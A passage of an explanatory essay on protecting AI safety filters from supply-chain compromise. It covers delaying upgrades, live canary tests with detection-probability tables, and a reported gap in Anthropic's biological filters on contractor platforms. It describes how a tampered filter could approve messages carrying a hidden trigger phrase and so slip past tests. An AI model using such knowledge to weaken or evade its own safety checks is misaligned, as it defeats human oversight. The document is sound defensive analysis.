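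However, a filter in a sealed environment can still give the wrong answer. Isolation does more to keep secrets safe than to keep results correct, so the company also needs a way to check what the filter does.

### Waiting before an upgrade

A waiting period helps only if somebody finds the malware before it ends. The known cases show how long that can take.

| Malicious release | Time until removal or public warning |
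|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| Mistral AI's npm packages, May 2026 | 3 hours 8 minutes |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days |
| flatmap-stream, 2018 | 52 days |

Waiting three days would have avoided the first four, but even a month would have been too short for the other two. The four that were discovered quickly all involved widely used packages and malware meant to steal credentials or spread, which tends to leave signs. Jia Tan's backdoor was built to stay inactive until its owner used it, and the code in flatmap-stream was inactive for almost everyone. A release that slightly weakened a filter would probably be more like those two. Waiting therefore protects well against theft, but much less against a safety tool that wrongly reassures its users.

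Waiting to install new versions protects a company partly because other users install them sooner and find the problems. A crash on a user's computer, for example, exposed the March attack on LiteLLM. The defence could still work if everybody waited, because security companies examine new packages without using them in real products. A researcher at one of these companies reported the October attack 27 minutes after the upload. As more companies wait, they depend more on this work.

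The stronger objection is that waiting delays urgent fixes. Attackers began to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's gateway within days of its disclosure in April 2026. Even if a fix comes out on the day of disclosure, attackers may strike before a company that waits a week has installed it.

PyPI sensibly advises letting security fixes skip the wait, but attackers can also claim an update is urgent, as several accounts did when they pressed Debian to adopt the backdoored XZ Utils. A company can reduce this risk by requiring an entry in a public vulnerability database before making an exception, and by having somebody read the changes. It can also switch off the vulnerable feature while it waits, if its product can do without it.

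### Live tests with messages that must be blocked

In a *live test*, an operator sends the real system a message that the filter should block and checks whether the filter blocks it. The message can be harmless. For example, the operator could add a made-up word to the filter's list of banned words and send that word every hour. If the filter has stopped working completely, a single test will reveal it.

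Partial faults take more tests to detect. If a faulty filter lets through a share *f* of the messages it should block, the chance that a test with one such message, chosen at random, fails to reveal the fault is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent tests all fail to reveal it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of bad messages let through | All 10 tests miss the fault | All 100 tests miss it | All 1,000 tests miss it |
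|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a fault appears in 5 percent of tests, an operator who runs ten tests will probably miss it, while one who runs a hundred will almost certainly find it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, an operator needs 59 tests for a 5 percent fault and 299 for a 1 percent fault. An automated system could easily run 299 tests a day by sending one about every five minutes.

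The calculation assumes that a working filter would block every test message, but filters based on AI models make mistakes. If a healthy filter misses 1 percent of test messages, then 100 tests a day will produce at least one miss on about 63 percent of days, and staff may soon ignore the alarm. An operator can avoid this by using messages that a trusted copy of the filter blocks reliably, or by raising the alarm only when misses become more frequent than usual.

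The tests also have to be independent. A hundred versions of the same sentence may all exercise the same part of the filter and reveal little more than one test would. It helps to cover every category the filter should block and every language customers use. The program that runs the tests should be separate from the gateway, because a compromised gateway could report blocks that never happened.

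More tests do not help if none of them reaches the fault. For most of a year, Anthropic's biological filters let through everything on the contractor platforms. If the company had sent a thousand test messages a day through its public service, where the filters were running, every test would have passed, because *f* was zero for those messages. One test message sent through a contractor's account would have found the problem on the first day.

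An operator can test each of its routes but not every possible message. If somebody altered a filter to approve any message containing a particular phrase, the tests would miss the change unless a test message contained that phrase. To find a change like that, the operator would have to compare the filter's files with a trusted copy or have someone read the changed code.
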